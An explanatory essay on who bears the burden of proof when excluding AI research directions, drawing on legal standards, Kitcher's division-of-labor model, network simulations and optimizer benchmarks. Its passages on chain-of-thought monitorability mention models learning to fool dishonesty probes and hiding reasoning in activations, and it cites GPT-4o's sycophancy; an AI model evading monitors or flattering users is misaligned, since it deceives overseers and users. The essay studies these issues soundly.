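# Burden of Proof for Excluding Research Directions in AI Development

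## What does it mean to exclude a research direction, and who has to prove what?

A research direction is a family of methods or aims that several teams could pursue in building or studying artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as a type of architecture or a way of training. Exclusion covers every decision that keeps people from pursuing a direction or using its results, from an informal taboo to a criminal ban. For example, a funder might turn down every proposal of a certain kind, or a company might promise never to train its models in a certain way. A direction that dies out because nobody finds it interesting has not been excluded.

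Decisions to exclude a research direction often have to be made before there is enough evidence to settle the matter. Those who want to exclude a method suspect that it will fail or do damage, and those who want to keep it suspect otherwise, but neither side can yet show that it is right. Until one can, the side that doesn't bear the burden of proof gets its way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the same problem for governments as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may be useless or even harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave societies exposed.

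### Burden, standard and presumption

A criminal trial separates three ideas that people outside the courts often confuse. The burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence. It falls on the prosecution, so if the prosecutor presents none, the accused goes free without having to offer a defense. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be, which in a criminal trial is beyond reasonable doubt. The presumption is the court's default while the evidence is missing or inconclusive, which is to treat the accused as innocent.

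The standard of proof can change without changing who bears the burden of proof. A plaintiff in a civil suit has to prove the case, just as a prosecutor does in a criminal trial, but only to a probability above 0.5. Courts refuse to put a number on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but legal writers typically assume 0.9 or 0.95 for the sake of discussion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence*.

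Why so much higher? Kaplan, a legal scholar, answered in 1968 by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let P be the probability that the accused is guilty, A the cost of acquitting a guilty person and C the cost of convicting an innocent one. Acquittal carries an expected cost of P × A, and conviction one of (1 − P) × C. The court should convict when the expected cost of acquittal is the larger, which happens when

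P > 1 / (1 + A/C).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If convicting an innocent person is nineteen times worse, it is 0.95.

The same formula applies to research directions. Let P be the probability that a direction is harmful, A how bad it is to keep a harmful direction, and C how bad it is to exclude a harmless one. Someone who thinks keeping a harmful direction is 19 times worse than excluding a harmless one should exclude a direction whenever P is above 0.05, while someone who thinks the reverse should exclude it only when P is above 0.95. These two people can agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether to exclude the direction, and each may well accuse the other of ignoring the evidence.

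Kaplan's version counts only the harm from mistakes. Critics reply that it should also count the benefits of correct decisions, which for research means what the field gains by keeping a good direction. Another objection is that the standard shouldn't vary from case to case. On the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view, accused people have a right to a consistent weighting of the harm of wrongful conviction. A research method has no such right, so the objection is much weaker here, though researchers who lose their projects could fairly complain if their case was held to a different standard from the last one.

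### How a model learns, and what an overseer can read

Most of the AI disputes concern neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, or "neurons", and each connection between neurons has a strength, called its weight. To train the network, developers run it on many examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. No one writes the rules the network ends up following. In a network for images, the early layers may learn to detect edges and the deeper ones to combine them into faces. A language model learns in the same way to continue a passage of text piece by piece, and developers then usually train it further by rewarding good answers.

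A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its activations, the numbers that pass between layers as it processes an input, change with each input. These are the model's internals, as opposed to the text it produces. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internals. One of its basic tools is the probe, a small classifier trained to detect a single property, such as dishonesty, from the activations. Whether developers should also train the model itself on these readings is disputed, because the model might learn to fool the probe.

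Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, explains why this text can be informative. Nearly all frontier models (the most capable general models at a given time) use the transformer architecture. While a transformer produces one piece of text, information moves through its layers in only one direction, so a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only through text the model has already written. A long enough series of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, which people can normally read because models learn from human writing. The argument is weaker for an architecture with recurrent depth, which passes data through the same layers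 several times before it produces the next piece of text.

Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell from a model's reasoning, actions or internals what the model is doing. For written reasoning, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) splits it into legibility (whether a human can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer). *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) measures it by experiment. In one kind of test, researchers change something in the model's input, check whether its behaviour changes, and then see whether a monitor can infer the matching change in its reasoning. DiffusionGemma, which composes text in blocks, was about as monitorable as the ordinary Gemma model, even though its chains of thought were shorter, which would normally reduce monitorability. This may be partly because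 it still produces the blocks one after another. Someone who suspects that a new architecture obscures a model's reasoning can use such experiments to test that suspicion.

### From taboo to ban

In the weakest form of exclusion, nobody forbids a topic, but researchers learn that it brings trouble. *Forbidden Knowledge* (Kempner, Merz and Bosk, 2011) draws on interviews with 41 academic researchers about knowledge that people consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce. CBS News reported that, in an earlier paper from the same interviews, half of the scientists felt constrained by formal limits and even more by informal or unspoken rules. The sample is small and the interviews are much older than the current AI disputes, but the mechanism is easy to recognise. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* lists ostracism, public shaming and double standards in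 hiring among the tools of "soft" censorship, along with mentors' quiet warnings that a project could damage a career. HealthDay's *Scientists Shy Away From Controversial Research* points out that formal rules are at least visible and open to political change. A taboo involves no recorded decision, so nobody has to defend the exclusion.

Refusing to fund or publish research goes a step further. The United States at one time barred federal money for most research on embryonic stem cells, which held the work back without making it a crime. Journals can have a similar effect by rejecting papers. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) recounts that after biologists published a synthesis of poliovirus, worries about bioterrorism led to demands that editors reject or alter papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefits.

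A company can also promise not to use a method, but the promise binds only that company, which can usually take it back. Korbak and colleagues want to preserve readable chains of thought but are wary of unconditional promises. If rewarding a model for good reasoning steps as well as good answers made it much safer but slightly harder to monitor, a developer might be right to accept that tradeoff, and an unconditional promise would rule it out. They recommend instead that developers consider monitorability when they choose an architecture, and explain the choice publicly if they deploy the model.

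Licensing reverses the default by prohibiting a method until an authority approves its use, so the applicant has to produce the evidence. Under a legal ban, an applicant's evidence makes no difference until the law changes. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), combines bans with monitoring. States would prevent "prohibited" AI research and monitor "controlled" research, and an international body could move the line between them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check compliance, but deliberately leaves open the harder question of where that line should be.

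According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a government in the United States would need hard evidence of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to restrain AI research in advance. So whoever imposes the strongest exclusion bears a very heavy burden of proof, at least in that country. The taboo may well affect more researchers, but it requires no one to prove anything.

### Studying, publishing, training, relying

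"No work on this method" can mean that nobody may study the method, that nobody may publish results about it, that no company may train a frontier model with it, or that nobody may cite it as proof that a model is safe. In the case of the probe for dishonesty, a university group can train a small model against the probe and see whether the model becomes more honest or just harder to read. Publishing the recipe lets others copy it. A company that uses the recipe on a frontier model exposes its customers to whatever goes wrong. A company that tells a regulator "the model is safe, because the probe found nothing" is making a factual claim that could be false even if all the research behind it was harmless and useful.

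Hagendorff's scale of publication runs from the mere idea through pseudocode and a detailed paper to trained models, source code and a finished product. The more a researcher shares, the less expertise a malicious user needs. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) also consider when to release work and to whom. Their example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first declined to release in full because of "concerns about malicious applications". Some researchers supported the decision, and many prominent ones attacked it. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest assessing risks before a project starts, so that researchers can drop a dangerous direction or watch it closely, which might reduce the need for secrecy later. They admit that this is hard because so much AI research produces general capabilities with no fixed use. Unlike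 limiting publication, dropping a direction also prevents anyone from learning whether the suspicion about it was correct.

US drug law already sets a different burden of proof for testing a drug than for selling it. An application to test a new drug on people takes effect after 30 days unless the FDA, the US drug regulator, orders a hold. The grounds for a hold, listed in the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, include an unreasonable and significant risk to the subjects and too little information to assess the risk. The applicant therefore has to provide enough information about risk, but doesn't have to prove that the drug works before testing it. To sell the drug, the applicant must supply "substantial evidence" that it works. According to the FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), one well-controlled trial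 with confirmatory evidence can be enough, but the benefits must still outweigh the risks.

The FDA faces the opposite rule for dietary supplements, such as vitamins and herbal pills. US law generally presumes them safe and leaves it to the agency to prove otherwise, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Dietary Supplements* (2014) explains. Congress chose this difference, which the products' chemistry does not account for.

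AI developers have sometimes accepted the heavier burden of proof. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, although nobody had shown that they would. Korbak and colleagues want developers to study and invest in chain-of-thought monitoring, but they set a stricter standard for relying on it. They warn that when a task does not force the model to reason in writing, a clean chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety, because the harmful reasoning may have taken place in the model's activations.

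The same difference came up on LessWrong, a web forum popular with AI safety researchers, under a post that argued for stopping AI safety research. One commenter said the burden was on the post's author to show that current safety work is not incremental progress towards work that will matter for superintelligent AI. The commenter argued that people generally solve hard problems by solving easier related ones first, and that it would have been hard to land rockets on barges before anyone had invented basic automatic controllers and seen how they fail. A critic replied that the burden lies with those who claim that any combination of techniques could make a very dangerous system safe. The first commenter thought the two positions were compatible. OpenAI would have to prove its claim if it had a very dangerous future model and said specific techniques made it safe, but the commenter thought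 the history of technology still gave reason to expect research on real safety problems to do more good than harm.

In court terms, I think the agreement is that stopping a study and certifying a model are separate cases, and a different party bears the burden of proof in each.

The two still disagreed about whether the comparison with rockets holds. The critic doubted that a system that keeps learning by itself is the kind of problem engineers have generally managed to solve. Another participant set a higher standard, arguing that safety research has to bring working safety closer faster than it brings dangerous AI closer, and that incremental progress alone does not show this.

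A puzzle from evidence law applies to this disagreement. A bus injures somebody in a town where one company owns 75% of the buses, and there is no other evidence. The probability that the bus belonged to that company is 0.75, which is above the civil threshold, yet most lawyers would call the evidence insufficient. The record of past technologies is similar evidence, because it shows how such cases usually go but nothing about the case at hand. That may be enough to presume that research can continue, but it is far too little to certify a particular model.

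### Failure, harm and wrong aims

People who want to exclude a research direction may believe that the method fails, that it does harm, or that its aim is wrong, and evidence that answers one of these objections often doesn't address the others. Testing a claim that a method fails requires comparing it with a baseline, the existing or simplest method. If the claim holds up, it is a good reason to stop funding or relying on the method, but a poor reason to ban it, because a method that fails without doing other harm mostly wastes the time of the people who chose it.

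When the objection to a method is harm, the evidence has to address how likely the damage is and how bad it would be. A method can do harm by working well. For example, an architecture with recurrent depth might reason better than its rivals but leave overseers with less of its reasoning to read, and its benchmark scores would not settle whether that is acceptable.

If a research project's aim is wrong, achieving it makes matters worse. Hagendorff mentions software that two researchers built to detect people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. A critic who thinks nobody should build such software will not change their mind on learning that it is accurate. Experiments can show what the software does, but they can't settle the ethical dispute over its aim.

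Hagendorff divides forbidden knowledge slightly differently. Knowledge can be forbidden because of its nature, mostly in religious settings; because of the methods needed to get it, such as unethical experiments on people; or because of its consequences. The consequences category corresponds to harm, and the nature category is close to a wrong aim. The scheme has no category for failure, because a method that does not work produces no dangerous knowledge to forbid.

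People often argue on several grounds at once. The critic on LessWrong held that safety research will fail, because there are fundamental limits to how far anyone can control advanced AI, and that it does harm, because it makes models more usable and so helps companies keep scaling them up. These two claims need separate evidence, since proving one would not prove the other.

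## Why keep research directions alive that most experts doubt?

Someone who expects a research direction to fail has a good reason not to work on it, but not necessarily a reason to want everyone else to stop. Defenders of pluralism, the policy of supporting several competing directions at once, can accept that the experts' doubts are reasonable. They argue that if everyone acts on the same doubts, the field will miss discoveries that a more divided field would make.

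The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave an uncompromising version of the argument in the late 1890s. His rule was that to learn, you must want to learn and not be satisfied with what you already tend to think. He added a corollary that he said belonged on every wall of the city of philosophy: "Do not block the way of inquiry." The blog post *In the Way of Inquiry • Obstacles* (2015) reproduces the passage, and Pelkey, in *Emptiness and desire in the first rule of logic*, warns that readers often mistake the corollary for the rule. The corollary goes further than the rule's demand that researchers doubt their own opinions, because taken literally it means that no evidence could meet the burden of proof for excluding a direction. It also does little to help a funder choose among forty proposals with money for ten.

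### Dividing ten teams between two methods

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, modelled the funder's problem mathematically. He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule, either by studying X-ray photographs or by guessing and building toy models. They all agree that a chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so, being rational, they all use X-rays. But only the toy models would have worked, and the chemists "are still working on the problem".

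Suppose that a field has ten teams and two methods, and that only one of the methods can work. Experts think method A is the right one with probability 0.7 and method B with probability 0.3. A team on the right method succeeds with probability 0.3, independently of the other teams, and a team on the wrong method never succeeds. If all ten teams choose A, the chance that at least one succeeds is

0.7 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) ≈ 0.68.

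The first 0.7 is the probability that A is right, and the second is the probability that a team fails even if it is. The part in brackets comes to 0.97, so if A is right, ten teams will almost certainly find the answer. Nearly all the remaining risk is that A is wrong, and an eleventh team on A would do nothing about that. With six teams on A and four on B, the chance of success rises to

0.7 × (1 − 0.7⁶) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7⁴) ≈ 0.85.

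| Teams on A | Teams on B | Chance that the field succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 68% |
| 9 | 1 | 76% |
| 8 | 2 | 81% |
| 7 | 3 | 84% |
| 6 | 4 | 85% |
| 5 | 5 | 83% |

Whether anyone works on B matters much more than the exact split. Dividing teams equally loses only about one point compared with the best split, while excluding B loses about 17.

Kitcher's general formula gives the same answer. Let N be the number of workers, p₁ and p₂ the probabilities that each method would succeed with unlimited effort, and k a measure of how quickly the methods respond to extra workers. The best number to put on the first method is

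n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k,

which in the example is about 6.2. Splitting pays when there are many workers, when methods respond quickly to effort, or when the two methods are close in promise. With ten teams, it is worth moving one of them to B as long as B has more than about a 4% chance of being right. With twenty teams, that threshold falls to about 0.1%, so a large field has reason to support much stranger ideas than a small one.

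Kitcher separates believing a theory from pursuing it, so researchers can work on a theory without believing it. He points out that pursuing the less likely theory looks irrational for a scientist working alone but can make sense for a member of a community. His example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces, yet a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it, even if du Toit's own choice was irrational.

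Kitcher argues that the desire for fame can lead some scientists to work on the less promising method. Suppose that whoever finds the answer wins a prize, and that all the teams on the successful method are equally likely to win it. Each team on A then has a smaller chance of winning as more teams join, so some teams will prefer B. In the example above, teams would keep switching until eight were on A and two on B. That gives the field an 81% chance of success, compared with 68% if the scientists don't care about fame and all choose the better method. An informal taboo weakens this incentive, because a researcher who expects colleagues to shun anyone working on B has less to gain from the prize.

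Ambition doesn't always divide researchers well among methods. Some methods yield almost nothing until enough people work on them, so a researcher who switches alone gains nothing, and the whole community can get stuck on the method it already uses. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a large group at once.

### How a field stops testing a good idea

Kitcher's scientists know the odds, but real scientists have to learn them, and they learn about a new method only while somebody is using it. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this problem in computer simulations published in 2007 and 2010. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains them with an example from medicine. Doctors have an old drug that works half the time and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor starts with a random degree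 of belief that the new drug is better. In every round, doctors who think the new drug is probably better prescribe it, and the rest prescribe the old one. They then use their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to to revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

In the simulations the new drug really is better, but a run of bad luck can make it look worse. If every doctor sees the unlucky results, they may all go back to the old drug. They already know how well the old drug works and learn nothing about the new one by prescribing it, so they never discover their mistake. If the doctors instead form a ring and each hears from only two neighbours, some never see the unlucky results and continue to prescribe the new drug. Their data can later lead the others to switch back. Zollman found that sparse networks took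 longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better drug. Giving the simulated doctors more extreme initial beliefs also helped, because it made them slower to change their minds. In both cases the benefit comes from transient diversity, which is disagreement that lasts long enough for the evidence to accumulate and then ends.

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with a much wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times for each. Zollman had set the new drug's success rate at 50.1%, barely above the old drug's 50%. With ten doctors who each treated 1,000 patients a round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. The ring also gave larger groups little benefit. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group settled on the better drug in 99.12% of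 runs and the ring in 100%, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds and the connected group only 20.

So limiting communication helps only when a few researchers with little data are comparing theories that are almost equally good. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think it is better for some researchers to keep testing the theory that looks worse, or for the field to demand more data before giving up on a theory. Zollman (2025) now writes in *Beliefs and Social Networks* that there is no unequivocal answer to whether more connections are good or bad.

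Transient diversity itself has held up better. Rosenstock and colleagues found that it mattered in all the models they discussed, and *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many of the mechanisms known to help teams solve problems work by increasing it. However, Pöyhönen (2017) used a different kind of model and found that diversity in how scientists learn helps only when the problem is hard enough. A few experiments would probably reveal a new AI architecture twice as good as the transformer, whatever most experts thought beforehand, but a small gain in safety that shows up only after expensive training is much easier to miss.

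These models are very simple, and Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real communities they describe. But they do illustrate that a field that keeps a bad method goes on collecting evidence that it is bad, while a field that drops a good one stops collecting the evidence that would correct the mistake. This is a reason to put a heavier burden of proof on people who want to end a direction completely than on those who want a few teams to continue.

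Zollman's own historical example was stomach ulcers. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist named Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but his method was unsuitable for detecting the relevant kind. On the usual account, his study persuaded the field to give up the theory that bacteria cause ulcers, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori* in the 1980s. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language literature of the decade before Palmer's paper and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the theory. Earlier bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, others had failed to reproduce their results, and an operation that reduced stomach acid seemed to work. The story is therefore poor evidence that too much communication misleads scientists, but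 doubts that seemed reasonable still kept the field from the right answer for decades.

### Neural networks and the hardware lottery

AI's best-known example is the neural network. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a network with a single layer of adjustable weights. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert then proved in their book *Perceptrons* (1969) that such networks have strict limits. A single-layer perceptron cannot tell whether exactly one of two inputs is switched on. Extra layers remove that limit, but at the time nobody had a good way to train them. Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would lead nowhere, though they called checking this an important research problem. Their theorems are still correct, but it was their unproved suspicion about extra layers that gave people a reason to abandon the whole direction, and that suspicion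 was wrong.

In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council and concluded that no part of the field had yet had the impact its founders had promised. He put much of the blame on combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program has to search grows so fast that methods that work on toy problems fail on real ones. British funders then cut back AI research at most universities, and large-scale support returned only in the 1980s. Lighthill was mainly criticising robotics and general problem-solving programs, not neural networks, and much of what he wrote was fair to the systems of his day. But the cuts left researchers having to prove that their field had a future while taking away much of the funding they needed to do so.

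Interest in neural networks revived in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that an algorithm called backpropagation could train networks with several layers. By the early 2000s many researchers had turned to other methods again. A minority carried on, and in 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a small programme, led by Hinton, that in effect kept a few teams working on the less popular approach. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a deep network (one with many layers), and most of the field followed within a few years.

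Better equipment was part of the reason for the change. The computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Deep networks need enormous numbers of simple calculations that can run in parallel, and graphics chips, designed for video games, happened to be good at them. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) cites Hooker's argument that the spread of such hardware was key to the revival of deep learning in the 2010s. A method that later won could well have lost an honest comparison on the computers of 1990. Some methods that look poor today may likewise just run badly on chips that suit transformers, so poor results on those chips may not be enough to show that a new method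 has failed.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see the shrinking variety of AI research as a possible sign that researchers are again sidelining good ideas for bad reasons. Researchers once neglected deep learning, partly because of gatekeeping against unpopular ideas, while industry put its money into expert systems, which follow rules written by people. Now deep learning dominates. The computing power needed to train models has been doubling every few months, and even top universities have a fraction of what the large companies have, which gives the companies an advantage in setting the field's goals.

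Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher, has seen several such reversals in his career. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he recalls that people once mocked neural networks as a dead end, that generating language was a niche topic before it came to define AI, and that reinforcement learning (training by reward) went from deeply unfashionable to the hottest topic almost overnight in 2022. He is now reluctant to dismiss any area outright, because he worries about steering people away from something important, and he prefers to judge each claim separately.

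Claims can be judged separately and still be judged strictly. Potts conceded in August 2025 that interpretability had not come close to making AI safer, and that he had no success story to offer. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, for instance, people noticed it from the model's behaviour and, as far as the public knows, fixed it without analysing its internals. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely on behavioural testing in the near term but also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to fail eventually. This is much like Kitcher's split between A and B. Similarly, Potts says that if he thought AI needed engineering results more than theories, he would hope somebody else was taking the opposite view.

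### Several goals as well as several methods

Kitcher's chemists all want the same molecule, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues deny that AI researchers have, or need, one shared aim. They criticize the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work, although they stress that nobody agrees on a definition. One problem they describe is the "goal lottery", in which luck or incentives lead a field to adopt a goal that its merits don't justify. Their example is OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to outperforming people at most economically valuable work and so reduces scientific and social questions to economic ones.

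They recommend that the field pursue many specific goals, with many possible routes to each, and spread its computing power more evenly among them. They think variety should be the default, but accept that a shared goal may sometimes be crucial, as in the response to climate change. So they think anyone who wants the whole field to converge on one goal should have to justify it.

This adds to Kitcher's argument, because if two groups want different things, success with method A may be worth nothing to one of them, however likely it was. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) argues that researchers can disagree about what they want without noticing. Those who think intelligence is a single capacity tend to prefer unified, general-purpose models, and they see steady improvement with scale as progress towards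 general intelligence. Those who think it is many separate capacities lean towards specialised models and see the same improvement as better performance on particular benchmarks. When experts agree that a direction is unpromising, their agreement may partly reflect what they want from AI.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they can't rule out keeping AGI as the field's goal and defining it better. But they argue that people usually adopt AGI as a goal because they want one unifying vision for the field, which conflicts with pluralism however carefully they define AGI. They seem right about the motive, but a large project with a single goal can still support many methods, and Kitcher's argument is for variety in methods.

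### Forgotten failures, finite resources and dangerous methods

Stories about neural networks and continental drift come from a biased sample, because people remember the dismissed ideas that later worked and forget most of the others. Potts ends his essay with a list of fields that people once considered irrelevant, such as number theory before modern encryption, and all of them later proved relevant. To know how often experts are wrong to dismiss an idea, we would need to count all the ideas they dismissed. Some deserved dismissal, such as Edward Rosenow's theory that bacteria in and around the mouth caused ulcers by spreading through the blood. The theory was wrong, and the surgery he recommended to remove the sources of infection could be life-threatening.

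This objection weakens the historical argument more than it weakens Kitcher's. Kitcher also praises the chemist Joseph Priestley for defending phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to release, long after most chemists had given it up. Priestley was wrong, but Kitcher thinks chemistry benefited from someone giving the theory every chance. The ten-team example doesn't require B to be right either, since it already assumes that B fails 70% of the time. It does require a believable estimate of B's chances, and anyone who bases that estimate on famous comebacks will set it too high.

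Limited resources are a more serious problem. If the field in the example had only three teams, all of them should work on A. Real fields also have far more than two methods to choose from, and they can't give a team to every idea with a one-in-a-thousand chance. Kitcher also found that when a method needs the whole workforce to reach its potential, everyone should work on the best one. Training a frontier model may be similar, since a company that put 40% of its computing power into a rival architecture might end up with two mediocre models. Small experiments use much less computing power, and scarcity is no reason to ban those whose benefits justify the resources they use.

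The argument is weakest for dangerous methods. The only downside in Kitcher's model is wasted effort. If a method could hurt people, the calculation must include that harm, and the people at risk may not benefit from the discovery. If the method does harm when it succeeds, extra teams only make the harm more likely. In the ten-team example, moving the first team to B raises the chance of success by about 8 percentage points. If success is worth 100 units and that team has a 1% chance of causing an accident, the move stops being worthwhile once the accident would do more than about 815 units of harm. The history of neural networks doesn't help estimate either the chance of an accident or the harm it would do, and deciding what to do without good estimates is a question about precaution.

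## What evidence shows that a new method has failed?

Whether a method works is easier to test than whether it is dangerous, because researchers can run it next to a baseline and compare the results. But a careless comparison can make a useless method look good or hide a real improvement. The results depend heavily on tuning, the search for good values of the settings that developers choose before training starts. One of these settings is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. A learning rate that suits one method can make another perform badly, so two teams can compare the same two methods and disagree about which is better.

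A fair test needs a strong baseline, equal tuning, repeated runs, several model sizes and a task that matters. If any of these is missing, researchers may reject a method that works or accept one that doesn't.

| Weak point of the test | How a bad method survives | How a good method loses |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | It beats an old method that someone ran badly | The baseline quietly benefits from the new method's help |
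| Tuning | Its inventors tune it for months and the baseline for a day | Outsiders run it with settings that suit the baseline |
| Number of runs | It has one lucky run | It has one unlucky run |
| Model sizes | Its gain disappears in larger models | Its gain appears only in larger models |
| Task | It scores well on a measure that predicts nothing useful | The testers pick a task outside its purpose |

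### What three runs can show

Suppose a new method truly adds 1 point to a benchmark score. Scores also vary from run to run, because each run starts from different random weights, and the standard deviation of this variation is 2 points. A team runs the new method and the baseline three times each and compares the averages. The difference between the averages has a standard error of

2 × √(2/3) ≈ 1.63 points.

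The team uses a 5% significance test, so it would wrongly find a difference between two equally good methods one time in twenty. The measured difference must reach 1.96 standard errors, or 3.2 points, to count as significant. Since the true gain is only 1 point, the team detects it about 9% of the time. In about 27% of such experiments, the better method has the lower average.

For an 80% chance of detecting the gain, each method needs

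n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2/1)² ≈ 63 runs,

where 0.84 comes from the 80% and 2/1 is the standard deviation divided by the gain. Detecting half a point would take about 250.

A finding of "no significant improvement" can provide almost no evidence that a method has failed if it comes from only a few runs. Someone who thinks a method is equally likely to add 1 point or nothing should lower their probability that it works from 50% to 49% after a negative result from three runs each of the method and the baseline. A negative result from 63 runs each should lower it from 50% to about 17%.

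Small experiments also overestimate the gains they find. A team with three runs can report a significant improvement only if it measures a gain of at least 3.2 points, more than three times the true gain. Later teams that fail to reproduce that figure may conclude that the method is worthless, even though it works and its gain is just smaller than reported.

Pairing the runs can greatly reduce the number a test needs. If both methods start from the same weights and train on the data in the same order, they may share much of their random variation. If the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of only 0.9, ten pairs would give a better than 80% chance of detecting the gain. But when a single training run costs millions of dollars, even ten pairs are too expensive.

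### Retuning the baseline

An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training, and for years the standard one was AdamW. It scales the adjustment of each weight separately. Newer optimizers such as Muon and SOAP treat a layer's weights as a matrix and use its structure. Papers proposing alternatives to AdamW often claimed training speedups of 1.4 to 2 times, yet most developers stayed with AdamW.

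Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that many of these papers had used a weak baseline. They compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on language models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, using between 20 and 160 tokens of text per parameter. For the smaller models, they tuned each optimizer separately, varying one setting at a time and keeping any change that clearly reduced the loss (the model's error in predicting text), until no further change helped. They measured each optimizer's speed-up as the amount of data AdamW would need to reach the same final loss, divided by the amount that optimizer had used.

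Several optimizer papers had compared their methods with a poorly tuned AdamW. They used the AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe, and changing the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimizer could therefore have beaten the GPT-3 settings by the claimed margin without being any better than a well-tuned AdamW. Against the retuned baseline, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup from Muon and SOAP fell to about 1.1 times, and Muon scored an average of 66.98 on practical benchmarks, compared with 67.15 for AdamW. A curve fitted to the results predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

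This was strong evidence against the claim of a twofold speed-up, but much weaker evidence that Muon would fail in large models. Wen and colleagues tested no models above 1.2 billion parameters, as they acknowledged. At that size, they also took most settings from curves fitted to smaller models. They checked this shortcut with a full search for AdamW, but the rival optimizers may have run with worse settings.

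Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argued that bad settings could explain the decline. They worked out how two settings, the learning rate and weight decay, should change as a model grows. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly vanished when the rules were wrong. Small errors matter here because loss falls so slowly as computing power increases. They estimated that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in the computing power required.

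The original study's lead author reached a similar result in a follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers held the overall magnitude of each weight matrix constant during training, and this version of Muon kept a 20–30% speed-up at 1.2 billion parameters. At 8 billion, it finished with a lower loss than AdamW, although they had picked the settings for both optimizers by hand.

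Larger tests have also gone well for Muon. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA trained models of up to 72 billion parameters, with 8 billion active at a time, and found that Muon and SOAP consistently reached a lower loss than AdamW. Benchmark results were more mixed. On the largest model, Muon averaged 63.5 in coding against AdamW's 59.0, but 80.8 in mathematics against 84.0. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained most of its flagship model with Muon because the model learned faster and more stably that way. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a modified Muon in the model that followed. Although a company's choice is not a controlled experiment, abandoning Muon because of the 2025 forecast would have been a mistake.

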